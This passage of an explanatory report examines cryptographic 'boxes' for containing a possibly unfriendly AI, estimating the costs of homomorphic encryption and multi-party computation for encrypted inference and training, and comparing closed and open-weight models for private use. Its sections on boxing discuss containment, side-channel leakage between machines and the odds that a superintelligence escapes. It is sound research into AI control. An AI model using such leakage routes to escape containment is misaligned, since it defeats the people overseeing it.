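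Obfuscation is much harder than homomorphic encryption. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide the workings of every program this thoroughly. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that the proof doesn't rule out obfuscating particular programs, or obfuscation using quantum computers. An obfuscated program that works only once could limit the developers to a single decrypted answer. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who worked on such programs with four colleagues, wrote in *One-Time Programs* (2022) that he hoped others would make them more practical.

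### Why encrypted weights cost more

Bel-0, Themis and Cachemir all leave the model's weights readable. A box has to encrypt them, because the weights are the AI.

Multiplying a ciphertext by a readable weight polynomial takes two polynomial products, while multiplying it by another ciphertext takes four, plus key switching. The server can add up many products before switching keys, so at best encrypting the weights roughly doubles the arithmetic.

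Themis's timings suggest how much worse it could be, because Themis already does both kinds of multiplication. In the first layer of Llama 3 8B, with a 128-token prompt, about 28 billion multiplications by readable weights take 5.32 seconds. The attention scores require about 67 million multiplications of one encrypted number by another, which take 0.34 seconds. Multiplying two encrypted numbers therefore takes about 27 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the matrices in attention are small and part of the time goes into rearranging numbers.

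Themis takes 11.1 seconds to run a typical layer, and about half of that time is spent multiplying by the weights. The layer would take about 16 seconds if those multiplications took twice as long, and about 150 seconds if they took 27 times as long. Encrypting the weights would therefore make the whole run roughly 1.5 to 13 times slower.

It would also take a lot of memory. The weights of Llama 3 8B would fill about 245,000 ciphertexts. Even with just enough modulus left for one multiplication, these would take up about 500 GB, compared with 16 GB in plaintext. Beam's 501 billion weights would take up about 32 TB.

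Boxing an ordinary program takes far more computation than boxing a neural network. A program looks up different places in memory depending on its data, and the box must hide those places from the server. One commenter in 2010 worked out that a program with 500 MB of memory would therefore have to touch all 500 million bytes at every instruction. A neural network avoids this problem because it performs the same operations whatever the input is. But many current AI systems also write and run their own programs, which inside a box would have to touch all of their memory at every instruction.

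### What has been trained under encryption

Researchers have trained small models on encrypted data, mainly logistic regressions (simple statistical classifiers) and small neural networks. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) at Zama, a French homomorphic encryption company, think that training a large language model entirely under encryption currently takes too much computation. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, they instead fine-tune an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, and encrypt only part of the computation.

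Their starting point is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to adapt a model cheaply. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and D:

**y = W × x + U × D × x**

In Llama-3.2-1B, a typical W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. Training changes only U and D, which together have 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many.

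The server multiplies the encrypted x by W, which is public. The client decrypts the result, adds its own U × D × x, computes softmax and the other nonlinear functions, then encrypts the outcome and sends it back for the next step. This hides the training text from the server, along with U and D, which contain everything the model has learned from that text.

The client decrypts each ciphertext after a single matrix product, so the system needs no bootstrapping and can use a much shorter modulus. Its ciphertexts are four to five times the size of the plaintext, compared with about 600 times for a fresh ciphertext in Themis.

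Encrypted training is still slow. One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop graphics card (an RTX 4060), or 216 seconds per token. The researchers compared five encrypted steps with the same steps in plaintext and found almost identical errors. They ran their longer tests, of 2,500 steps, in plaintext. At the measured speed, 2,500 encrypted steps of 16 tokens would have taken 100 days.

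Those plaintext tests also revealed a problem with encrypting everything. The system converts values to whole numbers, so it needs a range for them. When the researchers fixed one range per matrix in advance and used 8-bit numbers, training went well for about 700 steps and then became unstable. The final perplexity was 33.4, compared with 1.238 for ordinary training. Recalculating the range for each token and using separate ranges for different parts of each weight matrix brought perplexity down to 1.239.

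The client can recalculate the ranges because it sees the values, but a server that trains a model entirely under encryption can't do either. CKKS isn't restricted to 8 bits, but its polynomials and bootstrapping also work only within fixed ranges. The developers would have to guess those ranges before training, even though the model's values change as it learns.

Zama's system is far from being able to pretrain a model, which means training it from scratch on trillions of tokens. At 216 seconds per token, the laptop GPU would take nearly 7 million years to process one trillion. A data-centre GPU would be much faster, and Frery and colleagues expect the work to split well among many servers. But pretraining also has to change W, which their system never does.

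The system couldn't serve as a box, however fast it ran. The client decrypts the values after every matrix product and continues computing in plaintext, so part of the AI would always be running outside the encryption.

### Multiplying a training bill

*The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI of what it costs to train large models, up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive single training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates cover hardware and energy but not staff. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

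The final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. For Anthropic, it relies on a press report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total computing bill, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

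The table multiplies two of these bills by three overhead factors, using $500 million as a round figure for one frontier run. The last column shows how long Anthropic's entire computing budget, at that quarter's rate, would take to pay for the run.

| Overhead factor | One frontier run, $500 million in plaintext | Anthropic's training in 2025, $4.1 billion in plaintext | Time to pay for the one run |
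|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 billion | $41 billion | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | $500 billion | $4.1 trillion | 12.5 years |
| 10,000 | $5 trillion | $41 trillion | 125 years |

The last row is probably the closest to the overhead of encrypted training today. Training resembles reading prompts more than writing answers, because the model processes many known tokens at once. It also avoids the batching problem of encrypted chatbots, since all the data can be encrypted under one key. The fastest measured program takes 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B on an H100, about 3,000 times as long as the 0.03 seconds needed in plaintext. Encrypting the weights as well would raise this factor to between 5,000 and 40,000. The real factor would be even higher, because plaintext training uses batches much larger than 128 tokens, which makes it more efficient.

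By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass, in which the program works out how to change each weight, takes twice as much computation as reading the text. Based on this rule and the same figures, training Llama 3 8B, a small model, on a trillion tokens would take about 615 million H100-hours and cost $1.7 billion, even without encrypting the weights. The same training in plaintext would cost about $550,000. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $26 billion under encryption.

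### Does the case against boxing hold up?

The 2024 post concludes that encrypted training is infeasible and supports this with a range of overheads, an example and a formula. Its author claims no expertise in cryptography.

The range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the resources needed for plaintext has held up well. Bel-0's overhead factor of at least 58,000 falls within it, as do the slowdowns of the prompt-reading programs. Only Bel-0's overhead in time is below the range, and Belfort needs eight GPUs to achieve that speed.

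In one example, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. Llama 3.1 8B needs 8 billion multiplications by weights for each token, which would take more than 2,000 years at that speed. Bel-0 takes 0.59 seconds.

Nine seconds is plausible for a different type of encryption, which works on one bit at a time. The Hacker News commenter crackalamoo cites an overview of the field by Kun (2024) for a speed of about one millisecond per logic gate, the smallest step in a digital circuit. The schoolbook method of multiplying two 32-bit numbers uses about 6,000 gates, which would take about six seconds. Kun replied that schemes such as CKKS do better, although they have other problems. By the figures above, Themis, which uses CKKS, multiplies about 200 million pairs of encrypted numbers per second.

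The formula is wrong in a more important way. It puts the cost of homomorphic encryption at about

**λ⁴ × 2^L**

where λ is the security level in bits and L is the depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. By this formula, every extra step doubles the cost. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. If each needed only ten multiplications in a row, L would be 320, and 2^320 is a number with 97 digits. No computer could ever finish, yet Themis needs about 11 seconds for a typical layer and about 32 times as long for all 32.

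Exponential growth does occur in simple schemes without bootstrapping, because the noise gets about twice as many digits with each level of multiplication. With bootstrapping, the cost is roughly

**(multiplications × cost of each) + (bootstraps × cost of each)**

and twice as many layers take about twice as long.

Encrypted training is slow mainly because it requires so many multiplications. The computation is also extremely deep, since every step builds on the weights from the step before, but this depth adds little time. The server would have to bootstrap the updated weights after each step, which for Llama 3 8B means 245,000 ciphertexts at 18.8 milliseconds each, or about 77 minutes on an H100. A training step on a million tokens would take the same card almost 26 days.

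The post's conclusion holds for pretraining a frontier model, since trillions of dollars are unaffordable with or without the formula, but it doesn't hold for every kind of box. Under encryption with readable weights, a dense model with 27 billion weights could write a 50,000-token answer in about 28 hours for $810. Encrypting the weights would raise the cost to between $1,200 and $11,000 and the time to between two days and two weeks. For Beam, the answer would cost between $22,000 and $200,000 and take one to nine months.

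A government or a large company could afford that for one important question with a checkable answer. But these estimates are extrapolations, and nobody has run a model of either size under encryption. Because Hal improves himself, he would also need to train inside the box, which would incur the larger cost again.

### Incentives and concentrated power

The 2024 post also argues that AI companies wouldn't use a box even if it were much cheaper. They build powerful models to deploy them, and a box restricts deployment. Even if a boxed training run cost only ten times as much as an ordinary one, no company under competitive pressure would be likely to pay for it voluntarily.

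Anthropic could probably afford a tenfold increase in the cost of training, though with difficulty, since $5 billion is about half of what it spends on computing in a quarter. The larger problem is how far it would fall behind its rivals. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, spending takes about 20 months to grow by a factor of ten, five years to grow by a factor of 1,000, and nearly seven years to grow by a factor of 10,000. A company that boxed its training would be training models that its rivals could have afforded that much earlier. A law that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage, but only if other countries had the same law.

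The author also worries about what happens if the scheme succeeds, because whoever holds the keys and runs the tests decides whether anyone gets to use a superintelligent AI, and when. The author thinks this concentration of power could be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals, and proposes splitting the key among several organizations, so that a minimum number must agree before anyone can decrypt anything. The organizations would also split the computation among themselves with MPC, which the author estimates would multiply the resources required by another hundred or more.

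The organizations could probably avoid that overhead by sharing the key but not the computation. One of them would run the encrypted training as before, and the others would take part only in creating the key and decrypting the result. This protects against a single organization releasing or misusing the model on its own. It doesn't help if enough of the key holders act together, and the organizations would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as safe.

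### Splitting the AI among three machines

In a reply to the 2024 post, Lysandre Terrisse wrote that MPC would be several orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption and wouldn't rest on an unproven assumption. Terrisse had been working on cryptographic boxes since 2023. An earlier plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, relied on an encryption scheme for quantum computers, but Terrisse later found a flaw in the scheme. The new proposal, *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (July 2026), uses a method from the 1980s that runs on ordinary computers.

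The method hides each number in a straight line. To share the number 5, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three machines the heights of the line 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two machines could draw the line and read off the 5 at x = 0, but one height alone reveals nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so that every possible secret remains equally likely.)

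To add two shared numbers, each machine adds its heights. Multiplying is harder. If the second number is 2 and its line is 2 + x, the machines hold heights of 3, 4 and 5. Each machine multiplies its two heights, which gives 24, 44 and 70. These lie on a curve that passes through 10, the correct product, at x = 0. The curve is a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two. Another multiplication would produce a curve that three points can't determine, so the machines exchange messages after each multiplication to get back to a straight line.

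As a demonstration, Terrisse ran the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells that can in principle carry out any computation. Each step took about a second, three times as long as without protection. That is a small slowdown, but all three sets of shares were on the same computer, so no messages had to cross a network. The program was also written in Python and was slow even without protection, so the factor of three is a poor guide to the slowdown for a language model, whose plaintext version runs on highly tuned GPU software.

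MPC no longer has a speed advantage for language models, since FuseFSS needs more GPU time per token than Bel-0. However, both systems leave the weights readable. Encrypting the weights might narrow or reverse the gap, because multiplying two secret-shared numbers adds much less work than multiplying two ciphertexts. PUMA hid the weights of LLaMA-7B, but it ran far more slowly, on servers without GPUs.

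A private chatbot needs separate organizations to run its servers, but in a box the danger is the AI, so one owner could run all three machines as long as nothing leaks between them. Terrisse recommends keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have picked up signals from isolated computers up to 87.5 metres away. If a pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3,000 exchanges, a kilometre adds only about 20 milliseconds at the speed of light, compared with about five minutes for machines on opposite sides of the Earth.

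Terrisse's point about unproven assumptions is stronger than the one about speed. Homomorphic encryption is secure only if certain lattice problems are hard, and a box would have to hold an AI that may be better at mathematics than the people who chose those problems. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI's growing skill at codebreaking could give cryptographers more confidence in their hard problems, unless AI undermines all of them. Secret sharing doesn't depend on any such problem, but it does depend on the machines not leaking. Terrisse wasn't optimistic about that in the earlier plan, estimating that even a provably perfect box had only about a 5% chance of holding a superintelligence.

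### Christiano's guess of a tenfold slowdown

In the 2010 discussion, Christiano expected that boxing an ordinary program with the methods of the time would make it run a couple of billion times slower, even on dedicated hardware. But he thought cryptographers would find more efficient schemes, and guessed that a large program in a suitable language might then run ten times slower on 20 times as many processors, a 200-fold overhead in processor time.

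Bel-0 is the best test of Christiano's guess so far. Its user waits 74 times as long as a single plaintext user on one H100, and it needs eight GPUs, so it uses about 600 times as much GPU time. Boxing an AI also requires encrypting the weights, which would raise the GPU time to between 900 and 8,000 times that of plaintext. By that estimate, Christiano's guess was 4 to 40 times too low.

This comparison understates the overhead of encryption because it assumes that the plaintext machine runs only one copy of the AI. If that machine could serve a full batch on the same B200s, Bel-0's overhead would be about 94,000 without encrypted weights and between 140,000 and 1.2 million with them. Measured that way, the guess was too low by a factor of 700 to 6,000.

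## A cheaper model in the clear as the alternative

A hospital that doesn't want to show patient records to a model provider can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machine. The model runs in plaintext, so there is no encryption overhead, and nobody outside the hospital sees the prompt or the answer. The hospital has to keep intruders out of that machine, but it already has to do that for the systems that store the records.

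The best closed models are better than any model the hospital can download and run itself, and the best open-weight models need very expensive hardware. Encryption is worth paying for only if it gives the user something better than a downloaded model run on the hospital's own hardware.

### Coding agents on local hardware

imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) measures the trade-off for programmers. The Belgian research institute gave the same 64 coding tasks to models on its own GPUs, on rented hardware and behind commercial services. It published the results in July 2026 and added Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, a few days later.

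| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Median time per task | Sessions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open-weight model | One GPU | About a third | – | – |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 8 B200s | 62.5% | 26 minutes | 24 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | 8 B300s | 86.4% | 38 minutes | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, closed | Anthropic's service | 62.5% | About 5 minutes | – |

The last time is an estimate based on imec's remark that Kimi K3 was roughly eight times slower than its setup with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

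A company that can afford only one GPU solves about half as many tasks, 21 instead of 40. With eight B200s, it loses none on this test. However, 64 tasks are too few to establish a tie. The margin of error on each score is about 12 percentage points, so either model could be several points better.

Kimi K3's 86.4% result is less reliable than it looks. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which may have been in the model's training data, and imec advises treating the result with caution. Also, 86.4% of 64 tasks isn't a whole number, so some tasks are probably missing from that run.

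Local models are slow because a coding agent reads long files and many sessions share the same cards. With 16 sessions running, the eight B200s produced 170 tokens per second in total, and the B300s produced 122 with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 needed the B300s, which add about 20% to the hardware cost, because its 1.4 TB of weights would have left no room for a KV cache on the B200s.

imec concludes that owning a machine costs a company about as much as renting one if the company counts only the hours the machine is working. If an attempted task still takes 26 minutes on average with 16 sessions running, GLM-5.2 costs between $0.80 and $2.06 per attempt at hourly prices of $3.68 to $9.52 for each B200.

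But most machines are idle most of the time, because companies have to buy enough GPUs for the mid-afternoon peak and nobody uses them at night. imec cites average utilization of 15 to 22% for GPUs that serve internal developer tools. At 20% utilization, an attempt costs between $4 and $10.

Eight B200s at the lower price cost about $258,000 a year. That would cover the yearly AI bills of 35 employees at the 90th percentile of spending, at about $7,300 each. The median employee spends only $140 a year. imec advises against buying GPUs to save money, but considers having data that can't leave the building one of the better reasons to buy them. Renting by the hour would avoid paying for idle time, but the machine's owner could read the prompts unless the machine had an enclave.

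### The gap in late 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer a frontier model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The index combines nine benchmarks of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Closed | 58 | $10.04 |
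| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Closed | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | Closed | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since November | 46 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | Closed | 35 | $0.98 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum effort | Open | 32 | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores nearly as high as Claude Opus 5.5 for an eighth of the cost. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-priced models at 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. Someone paying for encryption would have even more reason to choose the cheaper closed model, because encryption multiplies the price difference by its overhead factor.

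The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader in this version of the index and only 3 points behind in the previous one. The same models were tested on different questions. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers can't train on that part.

Amazon's results for its open-weight model, Ergo, show the same effect. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its businesses, which it kept out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved on the first try.

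| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's coding tasks (private) | Amazon's very long tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Beam | Open | 42.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |

Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the public benchmark, but trail it by 20 and 27 points on Amazon's private coding tasks, and by 40 and 47 points on the very long tasks. A company that chose a local model from public scores alone could find that it performs much worse than expected.

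Ergo is much cheaper, though. Amazon reports that it costs an average of $1.41 and takes 14.3 minutes per coding task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division says this is a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 and about 3.5 times as fast, which implies that Opus costs about $14 and takes about 50 minutes per task.

The tenfold saving may not carry over to other work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran each model once on the same job, which was to turn a podcast transcript into a title, links and a summary. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, about three to five times as much. Both took about 3.7 minutes and picked the same title, but Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo 20. Opus also asked whether to leave out a personal topic, which Ergo included without asking.

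These prices are for running Ergo on Amazon's servers, which again puts the prompts on someone else's machine. Running it locally is harder. TrustList's *Ergo* lists the smallest version of the weights at 626 GB, which alone would nearly fill the memory of eight H100s. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimized the model for its own chips and that it's a little unclear how easily companies can run it elsewhere.

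*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis scale. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. An organization that uses open models but refuses Chinese ones such as Kimi is therefore about six months behind closed models instead of three.

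Other estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can handle. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* also finds a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

### Where Llama 3.1 8B stands

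The models that run under homomorphic encryption today are much further behind. Shortly before version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B* gave the model an estimated score of 7. The Decoder reports scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 57 for Kimi K3 on an earlier version of the index. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but no plausible correction would bring a score of 7 near those of the leading models.

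The slightly older Llama 3 8B, which Themis and Cachemir use, scored 29.6% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3 Instruct 8B*. The test consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would give 25%. The model scored 5.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents that work on a command line.

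In plaintext, the newer 8B model has a median price of 5 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. This is in line with the 8-cent baseline for a full H100. Anyone with a desktop graphics card can also run the model privately at home. Bel-0's encrypted version costs at least $4,810 per million output tokens for the same answers, so it makes sense only for someone who can't run even a small model.

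### When encryption pays

A fairer test for encryption is a better model than the user could run at home. Suppose a task is worth V dollars if the model succeeds and nothing if it fails. The better model succeeds with probability s₁ and costs c₁ per task in plaintext, so it costs k × c₁ with an overhead factor of k. The cheaper model runs locally, succeeds with probability s₂ and costs c₂. On average, the user gains

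**s₁ × V − k × c₁** with the better model under encryption, and

**s₂ × V − c₂** with the cheaper model in the clear.

Encryption pays if the upper figure is larger than the lower one, which is the case when

**V > (k × c₁ − c₂) / (s₁ − s₂)**

The table shows this calculation for two sets of numbers. The first is illustrative, with prices of $1 and $0.10 and success rates of 85% and 65%. The second uses Amazon's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Ergo, with prices of $14.10 and $1.41 per task and success rates of 85.3% and 65.4%.

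| Overhead factor k | Break-even value, illustrative prices | Break-even value, Amazon's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | $4.50 | $64 |
| 1.05 | $4.75 | $67 |
| 100 | $500 | $7,100 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $710,000 |
| 58,000 | $290,000 | $4.1 million |

An enclave, with an overhead factor near 1.05, hardly changes the choice between models. On Amazon's figures, Opus is worth paying for over Ergo when a task is worth more than $64, and the enclave raises that threshold to $67.

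At an overhead factor of 10,000, each attempt with Opus costs $141,000. That would pay for many months of work by an engineer, who could also keep the work confidential. The table understates the cost of homomorphic encryption, since Bel-0's current overhead factor is at least 58,000 and the estimate for a large mixture-of-experts model is over a million.

The formula also applies only if the encrypted model is better than the local one. If the two are equally good, the denominator is zero and no task is valuable enough to justify encryption. If the encrypted model is worse, encryption makes the user worse off at any price above that of the local model. The encrypted model is worse today. Beam, the open-weight model behind the frontier-size estimates, would cost at least $15,000 per long answer under encryption. It solved 26% of Amazon's private coding tasks, while Ergo, which a company can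 run on its own hardware, solved 65%.

If a wrong answer does L dollars of damage, V + L replaces V in the formula. A hospital might therefore pay for the better model even for a routine summary, since a missed allergy could cost far more than the summary is worth.

Retries favour the cheaper model. If Ergo's failures were random and a test could detect them, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 65% to 88%, above Opus's, for an average cost of $1.90. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the gain would be smaller. The Rundown AI points out that retries and human review reduce the savings from a cheap model.

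### Delay, idle machines and secret weights

The formula leaves out time. Under homomorphic encryption, an answer that takes weeks may be worthless when it arrives, however little it cost. But local models are slow too. In imec's test, GLM-5.2 took about 21 minutes longer per task than the commercial service. If a programmer's waiting time costs $1 a minute, that is $21 per task, far more than the hardware costs per task. Programmers can do other work while they wait, so the real cost of waiting is lower, but it still favours a fast closed model in an enclave over a slow local model.

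Idle hardware has a similar effect. If Ergo costs $1.41 per task on a machine that is always busy, it costs about $7 per task on one that is busy a fifth of the time, and the break-even value with an enclave falls from $67 to $39. Someone with a few tasks a month would pay far more than $7 for each, so an enclave would be cheaper even for trivial tasks. At an overhead factor of 10,000, idle time makes a negligible difference.

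The local model's success rate also depends on which models the user is allowed to download. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude Opus 5.5 on their own server, so a user who wants both Opus and privacy from its operator needs some form of protected computation. On the very long tasks in Amazon's test, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73% and Ergo 21%. With a gap of 52 points instead of 20, the break-even value falls to about two fifths of its earlier level, but an overhead factor of 10,000 is still too expensive for ordinary work.

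Providers also want to keep their weights secret, so a hospital often can't download the model it wants. In that case, accepting the overhead lets the hospital use a model it otherwise couldn't, and s₂ is the success rate of whatever it could get instead.

A licence can also restrict how a model is used, although it rarely affects private use. Ergo's licence lets companies run and modify the model for free. The Rundown AI reports that only companies that offer it to others as a service and have revenue above $20 million in any twelve-month period need a separate agreement with Amazon.

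### If open-weight models catch up

The gap between open-weight and closed models has opened and closed several times. SemiAnalysis scored models from different periods on a scale where the best result on each test is 100. On the early tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76 and the open-weight Llama 2 70B averaged 40. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. On the newest private tests, the gap is large again.

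The case for encrypting a frontier model gets weaker if the gap between its success rate and the cheaper model's narrows. The break-even value is inversely proportional to this gap. At an overhead factor of 10,000 and a cost of $1 per task, narrowing the gap from 20 percentage points to 10 doubles the break-even value from $50,000 to $100,000.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation but suggests that closed labs could dominate elsewhere, possibly by training directly on user feedback. A provider that can't read its users' prompts would find it harder to collect that feedback. Widespread private inference might therefore slow progress on the closed models that make it worth paying for.

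Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If encryption still multiplied the cost by 58,000, then in five to seven years encrypted inference at today's level of quality would cost what plaintext inference costs now. This estimate is optimistic because some of the savings come from mixture-of-experts models, which lose most of their advantage under encryption, and from long reasoning, which produces more tokens.

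Better small models would make encrypted models more useful. An 8-billion-parameter model that could reliably summarize a discharge letter would be worth running under encryption, whereas Llama 3.1 8B isn't. But a model small enough to run under encryption can also run on a desktop graphics card, so the local option would improve at the same rate. If the model is open-weight, the user can always run it locally and save the cost of encryption.

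A small model with secret weights is different. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on millions of confidential medical cases, and it classifies short messages correctly 90% of the time, while the best model that a clinic can run itself manages 50%. A 100-token answer from Bel-0 costs about 52 cents at the lower rental price, and the local alternative costs almost nothing. The break-even value is then

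**$0.52 / (0.90 − 0.50) = $1.30 per message**

despite an overhead factor of 58,000, because the plaintext cost of such a short answer is less than a thousandth of a cent. If Belfort reaches its projected price for 2027, the figure falls to about 9 cents.

Both success rates are invented, and the calculation depends on the difference between them. If a free model's success rate came within five percentage points of the encrypted one's, the break-even value at today's price would rise to more than $10 per message.
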